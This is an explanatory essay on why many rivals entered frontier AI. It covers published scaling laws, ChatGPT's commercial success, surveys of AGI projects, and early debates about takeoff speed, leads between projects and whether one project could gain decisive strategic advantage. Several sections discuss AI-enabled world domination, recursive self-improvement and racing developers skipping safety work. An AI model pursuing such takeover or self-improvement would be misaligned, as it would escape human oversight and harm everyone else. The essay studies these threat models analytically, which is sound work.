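# How published scaling results and commercial success drew many well-funded rivals into frontier AI

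## The question and the terms it needs

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given date. A general-purpose model can write essays, answer chemistry questions, fix software and operate a computer, whereas most older AI systems did one job each. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States sell frontier models, and Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai are some months behind.

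Much early writing about advanced AI pictured fewer competitors. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single project might get far enough ahead to dictate the future. Katja Grace (2014) summarized his chapter on this question for a reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. The summary explains that leading projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and that a lead of that size could be enough if progress becomes very fast near the end.

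In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by one point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 soon overtook it with 65 points, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then entered in second place, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship releases from those three companies and China's Alibaba between 9 and 18 November.

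Why are there so many well-funded rivals in frontier AI, and does their number affect anyone's chance of getting far ahead? A common explanation is that the early leaders showed others the opportunity, first by publishing results on what larger training runs would achieve, and then by proving that people would pay for the product. That explanation is plausible, but parts of it could easily be wrong, and checking it requires some idea of what building a frontier model involves.

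### How a frontier model is made

The work starts with data. Developers and hired data workers collect text (and images, audio and so on) from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a standard form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes this stage as potentially labour-intensive.

Pretraining comes next. The model is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) arranged in layers. For a language model, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. If the network gave the correct token a probability *p*, its error on that token is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. After each batch of text, the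 training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns some of the rules of grammar and some of the periodic table without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict tokens.

Pretraining a frontier model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A current AI chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws somewhat more than a kilowatt, so a hundred thousand of them need more than 100 megawatts of continuous power, roughly what 80,000 American homes use on average. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow.

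Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant until it goes through post-training. Developers first train it further on worked examples of the behaviour they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program strengthens whatever led to the better ones. People can decide which answers are better by comparing them and picking the one they prefer. For some tasks, developers can instead use an automatic check, such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running tests on a piece of code. Post-training needs less computing than pretraining and a lot more skilled staff, although developers increasingly replace some of the human labour with data that other models generate.

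According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence ends in late 2025, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model work longer on each answer, rather than from making models bigger. This matters for the explanation above because an outsider could learn a good deal about pretraining from a 2020 paper on the returns to larger pretraining runs, but nothing about how to do reinforcement learning on code in 2025.

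Finally, customers use the model. A developer builds it into a product (ChatGPT is a product, and GPT-5 was one of the models in it), adds filters and tools, and sells access by subscription or by the token. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. Each answer also uses a substantial amount of chip time and electricity. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 at its lowest effort setting, the model scored 35 on the index at $0.98 per task. At the highest setting, it scored 58 at $10.04 per task. A developer therefore needs enough chips to serve its customers, even if its model is excellent.

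The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of the data, labour and computing needed to build a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. That is far more than a university department can afford, but a large technology company, or a startup whose investors believe in it, can easily afford it.

### Who counts as a rival

A serious project is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose models from scratch and has the money and the intent to reach the frontier. Moonshot AI is an example. In October 2026 its Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on the index, but it had the best score of any model on one of the nine tests, which measures how well an agent carries out tasks in a computer terminal. A company that builds a customer-service bot on another company's model is not a serious project, even if the bot sells well. Some cases are harder to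 classify. Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, released a model in November 2026 that scored 20 on the index, but the model was deliberately small, so its score is weak evidence of what the company could do or intends to do. An entrant is an organisation that starts a serious project after others have shown that it can be done.

Hyperscalers are companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that run very large data centres and rent out the computing. They provide services to frontier AI developers and also compete with them. For example, Google's cloud business sells access to Claude Fable 5.2, while Google's own models compete with it for first place.

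An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. One example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has about 750 billion parameters. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter analysis published the day the model was announced, says the company planned to post the weights two weeks later. Once a developer releases the weights, it cannot recall them. The November flagships from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba are all closed, meaning customers send requests to the company's servers and never hold the model.

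Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), so that the student copies some of the teacher's abilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reasoning outputs from its R1 model to fine-tune another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, reportedly for about $10,000, not counting the cost of pretraining V3. Distillation can also work across companies, since the student's developer needs only the teacher's outputs. But as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, a developer cannot use it directly to surpass the best existing model, so a company that relied on distillation alone would always trail another developer.

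### What the rivals might be racing towards

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A system would qualify if it could take over the work of a company's accountant, lawyer and programmers with no more supervision than those people get. High test scores are weaker evidence of AGI than they seem. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted, which would be a fairly serious problem in accounting work.

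Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build more capable successors, with each generation speeding up the next. For example, a model might do the research for its successor in six months, and that successor might do the research for the next model in three. Companies already watch for the early part of this process. InfoCity's Russian-language news item *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model with a "high" rating for self-improvement, meaning the ability to accelerate the development of new AI. A model that makes human researchers faster is still some way from one that replaces them, which is what AI systems would need to do to build their successors on their own.

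A lead is the distance between the most capable project and the next, measured in either capability or time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps its own capability index, measures the lead between countries in time. It finds that since 2023 every model at the frontier of that index has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. So "several companies in at least two countries" is true of models near the best level but not of those at the very top.

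When progress speeds up, a lead can stay the same in months but grow in capability. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, and a follower retraces the leader's path seven months later. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(7/*d*), which is 2 when *d* is 7 and would be 128 if recursive self-improvement brought *d* down to 1. This is a toy calculation, since nobody has a capability measure for which "128 times better" means anything precise, but it shows why people who expect recursive self-improvement care about leads that look trivial today.

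Decisive strategic advantage is Bostrom's term for superiority great enough for complete world domination. Real examples are hard to find. In the discussion under Grace's summary, a reader, Joshua Fox, suggested the United States in 1945, which could in principle have used its monopoly on atomic bombs to subdue the Soviet Union before it recovered. Another reader doubted that losing a few cities would have subdued the Soviet Union, given what it had survived in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world that way, no small group inside it could easily have done the same.

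### The causal chain, and what would count against it

Published research helped draw rivals into frontier AI by lowering the technical uncertainty. Outsiders could see roughly what to build and what a bigger budget would get them. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 then showed that customers existed. New entrants attracted money and staff, some of whom brought knowledge from the leading companies. Some of these entrants failed, and the others are today's rivals.

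Rivals might have entered frontier AI even without the published scaling results and ChatGPT's success. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a guest passage in Grace's post that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, and that a small group with an advantage will still do research more slowly than everybody else combined. On that view, the publications and ChatGPT explain at most why rivals entered so quickly. To show that these signals drew rivals in, we need evidence that the rivals entered after them and *because* of them.

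Timing is the easiest part to check. The relevant date is when an organisation committed frontier-scale money, because a company may have had an AI laboratory for a decade and only decided to spend billions on it in 2023. If most of the organisations near the frontier in 2026 had made that commitment before the signals, the chain would explain very little. DeepMind, now part of Google, dates from 2010 and OpenAI from 2015, and both were aiming at AGI long before anyone had published a scaling law for language models. They are pioneers, so their existence doesn't refute the chain.

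The explanation could also be wrong about rivals' motives. A government that wants its own model to avoid depending on foreign companies might have funded one even if ChatGPT had flopped. Such cases would count against the claim that commercial success drew rivals in, but not against the claim that published results did.

It is harder to judge how much the published recipe contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how developers build the most advanced models. If entrants caught up anyway, perhaps they got the important knowledge from experienced staff or through distillation, and the papers mattered little. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that distillation is widely believed to have produced Chinese developers' fast progress, which several of the companies deny, and Interconnects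 argues that distillation is not the main story behind GLM-5.3. Late 2026 does not offer a clean test, because American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in the same autumn that the United States tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Estimates of the Chinese lag have grown from three to six months up to as much as nine, but if the lag does grow, it will be difficult to tell which change caused it.

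The chain predicts some failures, so a few entrants that never came near the frontier are consistent with it. If nearly all the entrants had spent the money, followed the recipe and still ended up far behind, that would count against the chain, because the signal would have drawn them in without giving them the information they needed. The reason for each failure also matters. If a company built a good model and then ran out of cash, its failure is evidence about costs, not against the recipe.

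Even the last link in the chain, that a number of rivals remains, depends on how one measures them. When Artificial Analysis moved its index from version 4.3 to version 5 in October 2026, the gap between the leader and the best model it classes as open-weight went from 3 points to 12. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. The order at the top also depends on the settings used. Mowshowitz has the leading models tied at 62 with Fable 5.2 one notch below its maximum effort setting. The number of rivals can be three or ten, depending on the cutoff, so anyone testing the chain should set the cutoff before counting.

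## How many rival projects early AI risk writing expected

People sometimes say that early writers on AI risk expected only a few projects to work on advanced AI. That could mean that few organisations would try, that many would try but few would have a real chance, or that the number wouldn't matter because one project would pull away from the others within days. The crowded field of 2026 is clearly evidence against the idea that few would try. It is much weaker evidence about whether a leader could pull away, since nobody has yet seen AI progress that fast.

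### Bostrom's front-runner

Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014) is the usual source for the idea of a single winner. Bostrom's argument there is conditional, and most of it depends on the speed of the takeoff, the period in which machine intelligence goes from about human level to far above it. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier post in the same reading group as Grace's summary, lists his three categories. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one lasts minutes, hours or days.

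The number of projects going through the takeoff at once depends on how long it lasts compared with the lag between projects. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit four months after Sputnik. If AI projects are similarly spaced and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader will finish before the runner-up has started. If it lasts fifty years, dozens of projects will be going through it at once, and departing employees will have decades to carry ideas from one to another. In a moderate takeoff, projects could overlap or not. Bostrom thought that even a runner-up who started before the leader had finished might end up far behind if progress was accelerating.

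The lag between projects can also change over time. According to Grace, Bostrom thought the change would depend on how quickly ideas spread, whether governments regulated the leading project or seized its gains, and how easily a project with a large lead could keep it.

Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which an AI does most of the work of improving itself. Grace noticed that, before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. Hanson, an economist and long-standing critic of the single-winner view, made a related objection to Bostrom's graph of a takeoff, in which the lines for human-level and civilisation-level ability stay flat while the AI climbs past them. He argued that flat lines make sense only if the project keeps its innovations to itself.

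Bostrom was fairly open-minded about the size of the winning project. He thought a route to superintelligence other than AI would probably need a big project. He was less sure about AI, because if the open literature already contained nearly all the necessary insights, a small team might add the last one and win. He also distinguished the people who build an AI from the people who control it, since thousands of engineers can work for a handful of directors. He expected governments that saw an intelligence explosion coming to monitor the leading projects or take them over, but he thought they might miss a small project that had been secret from the start. He was therefore picturing a world with more than a few projects, some of which a government might not be able to find.

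A reader called Larks took Bostrom to be arguing in the chapter that a rival with a close view of the leader's work would still need months to change its approach. Larks questioned this, since anyone who could read the leader's code could presumably just run it. Another reader, Daniel Filan, replied that the code might be specific to the leader's hardware, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing. Such delays would last perhaps a few months, so they could decide the outcome of a fast takeoff but would hardly matter in a slow one.

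### Whether improvements would travel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full-time on AI risk, had argued with Hanson about the same question in 2008, on a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that AI capability would at some point jump inside one project. His main reason was that an AI that is good at programming can improve the program that does the improving, whereas human scientists have been accumulating knowledge for centuries with brains whose design has hardly changed. He compared this with a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one further fission on average, and grows exponentially if it causes slightly more. Therefore, even if two projects were almost equally good, only one of them might take off.

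This gives a reason to expect a sudden jump, but it doesn't explain why rivals couldn't copy whatever caused it. Yudkowsky took up that question in his 2013 paper on the microeconomics of an intelligence explosion. He asked why the most advanced country hasn't left all the others behind, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. His answer was that countries that are behind can easily import knowledge from abroad. Early humans did leave chimpanzees behind, because the genetic changes that made humans smarter never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. A self-improving AI would be in the same position as early humans if nobody could transfer its improvements to a rival's AI. Yudkowsky expected such transfers to be difficult, because different projects would build their AIs on different designs.

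Hanson expected improvements to spread, as they mostly had before. Farming and industry each sped up economic growth enormously, but no single tribe or firm used them to take over the world, because other people copied the methods or bought the products. He asked readers to imagine a company that had found tools for making better tools and planned to use them only in-house until it was ready to take over much of the economy. It would have to make nearly everything itself, while its competitors could buy each part from whoever made it best. Hanson thought AI developers who shared and traded improvements would beat an isolated one for the same reason.

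He thought the dispute was largely about whether one change to a system's overall design, or architecture, could have a huge effect. Grace quotes him as saying he never saw this in nine years as an AI researcher, and that overall architecture mattered "a lot less than getting lots of detail right". If progress does consist of thousands of details, one project is unlikely to find them all first and has good reason to buy or copy the ones it lacks.

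So far, Hanson and Yudkowsky each look partly right. Frontier developers don't trade pieces of their models in the way Hanson expected, but ideas and staff have moved between companies easily enough that several have built similar systems within months of each other. It is still unknown whether that would continue once AI systems do most of the research, the stage Yudkowsky cared about most.

A project that gets ahead also has to choose between selling its technology and hoarding it. Grace thought one option would usually be obviously better. For example, a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret to try to seize power, even though writing might reasonably have looked like a way to speed up self-improvement. If the developer sells, its AI could become more productive than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because copies of the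 AI would work for many different customers.

### How big a jump would one project need?

Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make it equivalent to a $10 trillion project, which he described as still only a modest fraction of total output. A 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He considered a jump of that size conceivable but unlikely.

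But the required jump depends on the starting budget. A developer that spends $100 billion a year needs only a 100-fold increase to reach the same $10 trillion. Larger budgets weaken Christiano's objection somewhat, even if more companies have budgets that large.

A reader, diegocaleiro, objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce everyone, because it could aim to control a well-chosen part of the economy, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than the world economy grew. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, so governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm rob everyone else. He thought a sudden change in which resources mattered was a more realistic route. If AI research capacity went from being a small part of the economy to being most of it, a company with 0.01%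 of the world's resources could end up with 90%. But the change would have to be unexpected as well as fast, because people who saw it coming would try to get a share beforehand. The companies that entered frontier AI after 2020 were partly trying to get such a share.

AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* discusses a common form of the objection, that a winner would need more power to innovate than the rest of the world combined. History partly supports this objection. The Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few leading nations, but never just one, and they kept each other in check. However, the objection does not account for secrecy. A leader that reads everyone else's research and publishes none of its own can combine the world's innovations with its own, so it could pull ahead while doing only a small share of the total research.

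These writers therefore mostly did not assume that there would be few projects, and none of their arguments depends on there being few. Yudkowsky thought the number would matter little, because one project would take off first and the others couldn't catch up. Bostrom thought the same about a fast takeoff, but not about a slow one. Hanson rejected the idea, and Christiano accepted it only for rapid changes that surprised most of the world. Bostrom thought the number of serious projects would depend on the technology and on how much of it was public. Christiano came closest to predicting a small number. He expected countries at war to share technology within coalitions until at most a handful of competing factions remained, but there could still be many rivals before they joined forces.

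### What openness does to a race

The arguments above barely explain why outsiders would enter. Bostrom came closer in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he mostly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already did a good deal of this, for selfish reasons. Letting researchers publish made it easier to hire the best young ones, who wanted to show other employers what they could do. Doing original research also helped a company understand and use other people's work.

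Bostrom expected more organisations to have AI close to the best available if development was open. He reasoned that developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data, and that sharing algorithms, or even code, would remove one of those differences and narrow the gap between developers.

Bostrom then asked what kind of organisation openness would favour. Computing power can be bought and is fairly widely spread around the world, whereas almost anyone can make an algorithmic breakthrough. Sharing algorithms should therefore shift influence towards those who were already rich or powerful. But openness also has an opposite effect. In a completely closed field, each developer has to make every discovery itself, so Bostrom expected a large group's advantage to be more than proportional to its size. If the chance of winning rose with the square of a group's size, for example, a group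 ten times larger would be 100 times as likely to win. In an open field where the winner adds one last insight to a shared stock, it would be only about ten times as likely to win. Openness therefore helps small groups if ideas are scarce, and large ones if hardware is. Bostrom didn't claim to know which would be scarce.

Bostrom worried about a close race mainly because of safety. If making an AI controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished, a developer with a two-year lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead can't. The same applies if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. More competitors also make it more likely that at least one is willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each had an independent 10% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one was would be 27% with three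 competitors and 65% with ten, though independence is a big simplification because real companies influence each other. Bostrom cited a race model he developed with Armstrong and Shulman in this part of the argument.

He also saw advantages in openness. It would make the benefits of advanced AI harder for a small group to monopolise, and preventing such a monopoly was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for existing. But he saw a drawback in that openness would also make a singleton less likely. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making body at the top that can solve global coordination problems. He thought a world with many independent powers might not survive if some future technology made attack much easier than defence.

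Anything published decades before advanced AI would probably have spread widely by the final stage anyway, so early openness might do little to make the race closer at the end. A developer could publish at first and stop later, but then its early openness would not guarantee that it would share the benefits, which was one of the main reasons to want openness.

Bostrom distinguished openness about methods from openness about capabilities, which included expectations of future progress. He thought openness about capabilities would help governments and societies prepare, and noted more briefly that it might make the race worse. The scaling results published in 2020 included both a method and a forecast of what more computing would achieve. Such a forecast can help a government plan for AI, but it can also help an investor decide whether to fund a competitor.

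### Counting the projects

Around the time of Bostrom's paper, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried to count existing AGI projects. Its report, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), found 45. Most were academic or corporate, and all the larger ones were in the United States or allied countries.

Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum repeated the exercise in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) and found 72 projects with a presence in 37 countries. They searched sources including scholarly publications, the proceedings of AGI conferences, the company database Crunchbase and the code-hosting site GitHub, mostly between June and September 2020. They counted a project as active if they found any public evidence of activity from the previous three years. For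 each project, they recorded details including its institution, location, stated goals and approximate size.

Nearly all of the increase from 45 to 72 came from better searching. Of the 39 projects new to the list, 24 had already been active in 2017, and the updated count for 2017 was 70. Crunchbase, GitHub and readers' suggestions, which Baum had not used in 2017, accounted for 26 of the new projects. Without them, the 2020 total would have been 46.

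There were many projects, but most were tiny. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Only four had around 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were academic efforts in Lausanne to simulate brains. This is decent evidence, at least in 2020, for the view that many would try but few would be serious.

The United States led 32 of the projects and China led five, among them Baidu Research and Tencent AI Lab. American organisations took part in six of the nine projects with Chinese involvement, which Fitzgerald and colleagues saw as a sign of cooperation more than competition. They found no large government project and concluded that no government seemed to be aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. Nine projects had military connections, mostly through funding for basic research. Because the researchers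 searched public sources, mainly in English, they could have missed some projects, including secret ones, and they treated their count of 72 as a minimum.

They also looked for signs that long-term AGI research was producing short-term profits and found hints of this, but nothing like the profits from some other kinds of AI. That is roughly what one would expect if the commercial case for general-purpose AI became convincing only later.

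### Which of the 72 reached the frontier

Two projects on the list, DeepMind and OpenAI, clearly became frontier developers. The count rises to three if it includes parent companies, because Facebook, now Meta, had a project called CommAI on the list, and Meta sells frontier models in 2026. Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent also had entries and later trained large general-purpose models. None of them is among the leaders described above, but a generous definition of a frontier developer would include them and bring the count to six.

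Fitzgerald and colleagues considered Google Brain, Google's other large AI group, but left it off their list because it worked mainly on narrow AI. Google merged it with DeepMind in 2023, and the combined group builds Gemini. They also searched carefully for AGI projects at seven large technology companies, including Alibaba and Amazon, and found none. Six years later, Alibaba released a flagship model within days of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI releasing theirs.

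The main reason for these omissions was the survey's rule on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that every frontier developer now uses. The rule excluded projects that worked only on deep learning and related techniques unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. This was reasonable at the time, because there were far too many deep learning projects to examine one by one and researchers disagreed about whether the method could lead to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that if it could, the range of AGI projects would look substantially different from the one they had described.

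Selecting projects by their stated aims could also mislead. It is easy to say you want to build AGI, and the survey set aside another 39 projects that said so but showed little sign of doing it. Meanwhile, a company with a huge computing budget and no interest in the term could be much closer to the frontier than a university project with "AGI" in its name. The researchers knew that staff numbers were an imperfect proxy for the ability to build AGI, but companies often didn't publish their funding or computing power.

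A survey of large deep learning groups would have missed Anthropic and Moonshot AI, which did not exist yet, though it would probably have included Google Brain and Alibaba.

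## What the published scaling results told outsiders

Before Fitzgerald and colleagues' 2020 survey, OpenAI had published two papers relevant to whether deep learning could lead to AGI. Anyone with money could use them to estimate how much better a language model would get if they spent ten times as much on training it, though the papers didn't settle the question about AGI.

### A formula for the error

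In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They then measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. Loss is the average error per token (the −log *p* described earlier).

The loss followed power laws, meaning that multiplying a model's size by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. With plenty of data and training, a model with *N* parameters had a loss of about (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076, so doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Ten times the computing, if used efficiently, cut it by about 11%. Kaplan and colleagues also found that, at a fixed model size, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly, so an outsider didn't need to know exactly how OpenAI arranged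 its layers.

They also gave a simple way to estimate the cost of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or four, which makes six in total.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra computing to make the model larger. With ten times the computing, they would have made the model about five times larger and trained it on about twice as much text. They acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why the power laws held. They also noticed that two of their formulas contradicted each other at very roughly 10^24 operations, so the trends had to break down at or before that point. This was far more computing than they had used to train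 any model, but OpenAI's next model used about a third of that amount.

That model was GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight versions with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The loss stayed close to the earlier trend as compute grew by another two orders of magnitude. This was a real test of the scaling laws, because Kaplan and McCandlish had predicted that a giant model would keep improving and had used the laws to help choose its size and data.

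GPT-3 could also do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. It correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier system, which had been trained for the task and could look things up. Investors could therefore see that one expensive training run might replace many specialised ones.

### Chinchilla's correction

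Two years later, a team at DeepMind found that the recommended split between size and data was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways. They began by training models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recording which had the lowest loss for each amount of computing. They then fixed nine budgets and varied the model's size within each. A small model has too little capacity and a large one sees too little text before the money runs out, so the best size lies in between. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

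*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the added loss from using a finite model, and the third is the added loss from training it on a finite amount of text.

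The formula gives the best split of a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. More parameters mean fewer tokens, so a developer should enlarge the model until the gain from size no longer exceeds the loss from having less text. If the exponents are *α* for size and *β* for data, the best size grows as the budget to the power *β*/(*α* + *β*). The exponents are fairly similar, so this power is close to one half, and a developer with four times the compute should roughly double both the model and the text. The three methods gave powers between 0.46 and 0.50, compared with 0.73 from Kaplan and colleagues. In practice the rule became about 20 tokens per parameter.

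Hoffmann and colleagues thought the earlier team had gone wrong partly by using measurements from the middle of long training runs as the results of shorter runs, which made short runs look worse than they were. Later researchers blamed other details, such as leaving some parameters out of the count, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). The paper also found that DeepMind's advice held up well when its assumptions changed.

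DeepMind tested the advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, using about as much computing as it had used for its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Competitive forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023.

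### GPT-3 and Chinchilla worked through

| | GPT-3 | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 20 |
| Training compute (6 × *N* × *D*) | 3.15 × 10^23 | 5.88 × 10^23 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for finite text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss, 2022 constants | 2.00 | 1.94 |
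| Predicted loss, re-estimated constants | 2.01 | 1.97 |

The formula describes models trained on DeepMind's data, so 2.00 is the loss a model of GPT-3's size would have had on that data, and GPT-3's real loss on its own data could differ. With the 2022 constants, the shortage of text adds about four times as much to such a model's loss as its limited size does. Chinchilla also used almost twice as much computing, which explains part of the gap. With the same amount of computing as GPT-3, the 20-to-1 rule gives a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.96. OpenAI could therefore have had more than half of the improvement without using more computing.

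The last row comes from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*. DeepMind had not released its raw results, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. Their fit was

*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.35 + 2085/*D*^0.37

The original constants were off partly because the fitting program had stopped too early, which the DeepMind team confirmed. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 also made the fit worse. The original formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla, while the new formula implies about 20.

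Even the new constants are uncertain. The one estimated at 2085 has a standard error of about 1,293. Many researchers still use DeepMind's fitting procedure, although *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the grid of starting values it depends on as "entirely heuristic". I doubt any of this would have changed an investor's mind in 2022.

Both versions put Chinchilla slightly ahead. The difference between them would have mattered more to a company buying text for a much larger run, since training a model of a given size at 70 tokens per parameter takes 3.5 times as much text as at 20.

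### What a board could do with this

A company that had never trained a large model could now write a plan for training one. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 operations. If a chip manages 30 trillion operations a second in practice and rents for $1.50 an hour, the run needs about 2.9 million chip-hours, which would cost $4.4 million and take four months on 1,000 chips. The chip speed and rental price are illustrative, and a company could substitute its own figures.

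Hoffmann and colleagues also published estimates of the compute and training data needed for models of different sizes. By their first method, a model with 280 billion parameters needed about 10^25 operations and 5.9 trillion tokens, and one with a trillion parameters needed 1.3 × 10^26 operations and 21 trillion tokens. Companies could use the loss formula to predict each model's error before paying to train it. A cautious company could first train a few small models, check that their losses fell on a similar curve, and stop if they didn't.

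The same formula could have put investors off. With the re-estimated constants, spending ten times Chinchilla's budget on a training run lowers the predicted loss from 1.97 to 1.92, which removes about a third of the loss that any model could avoid.

The prediction was also an extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, and saw signs that the best model size grew more slowly than a power law at high compute budgets. It is still unclear why the loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025).

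### What the formulas left out

A company has to sell what its model can do, but the formulas predict only the model's loss. They don't show how low the loss must be before a model can write working software. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability. GPT-3 provided an example that nobody could have predicted from a loss curve. In a test where models guess the last word of a passage, putting worked examples in the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%.

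The formula also has no term for the quality of the text. With the 2022 constants, it predicts almost the same loss for models the size of GPT-3 and Gopher, but Gopher scored 60.0% on the exam questions and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Some of that difference probably comes from the data. Brown and colleagues had published their mixture, which was 60% filtered web pages and 3% Wikipedia, with the rest split between books and pages linked from Reddit. They also explained how they filtered the web pages, but they said little about what was in the two collections of books, so a newcomer would have had to assemble its own.

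The scaling formulas also assume that the training run goes well, and most newcomers had never done a run like this. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop where one participant compared training a model like GPT-3 to a large particle accelerator experiment, because separate teams have to build the computing infrastructure, develop the algorithms and look for problems in the model. Even OpenAI left some test questions in GPT-3's training data because of a bug, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

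And because the papers covered only pretraining, a newcomer would still have had to work out the later reinforcement learning for itself.

### How models like GPT-3 spread

The best evidence on what newcomers found difficult is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 Rethink Priorities study of GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier used "diffusion" to mean the spread of trained models, code, datasets and algorithms from one developer to another, whether through open publication, replication, theft or leaks.

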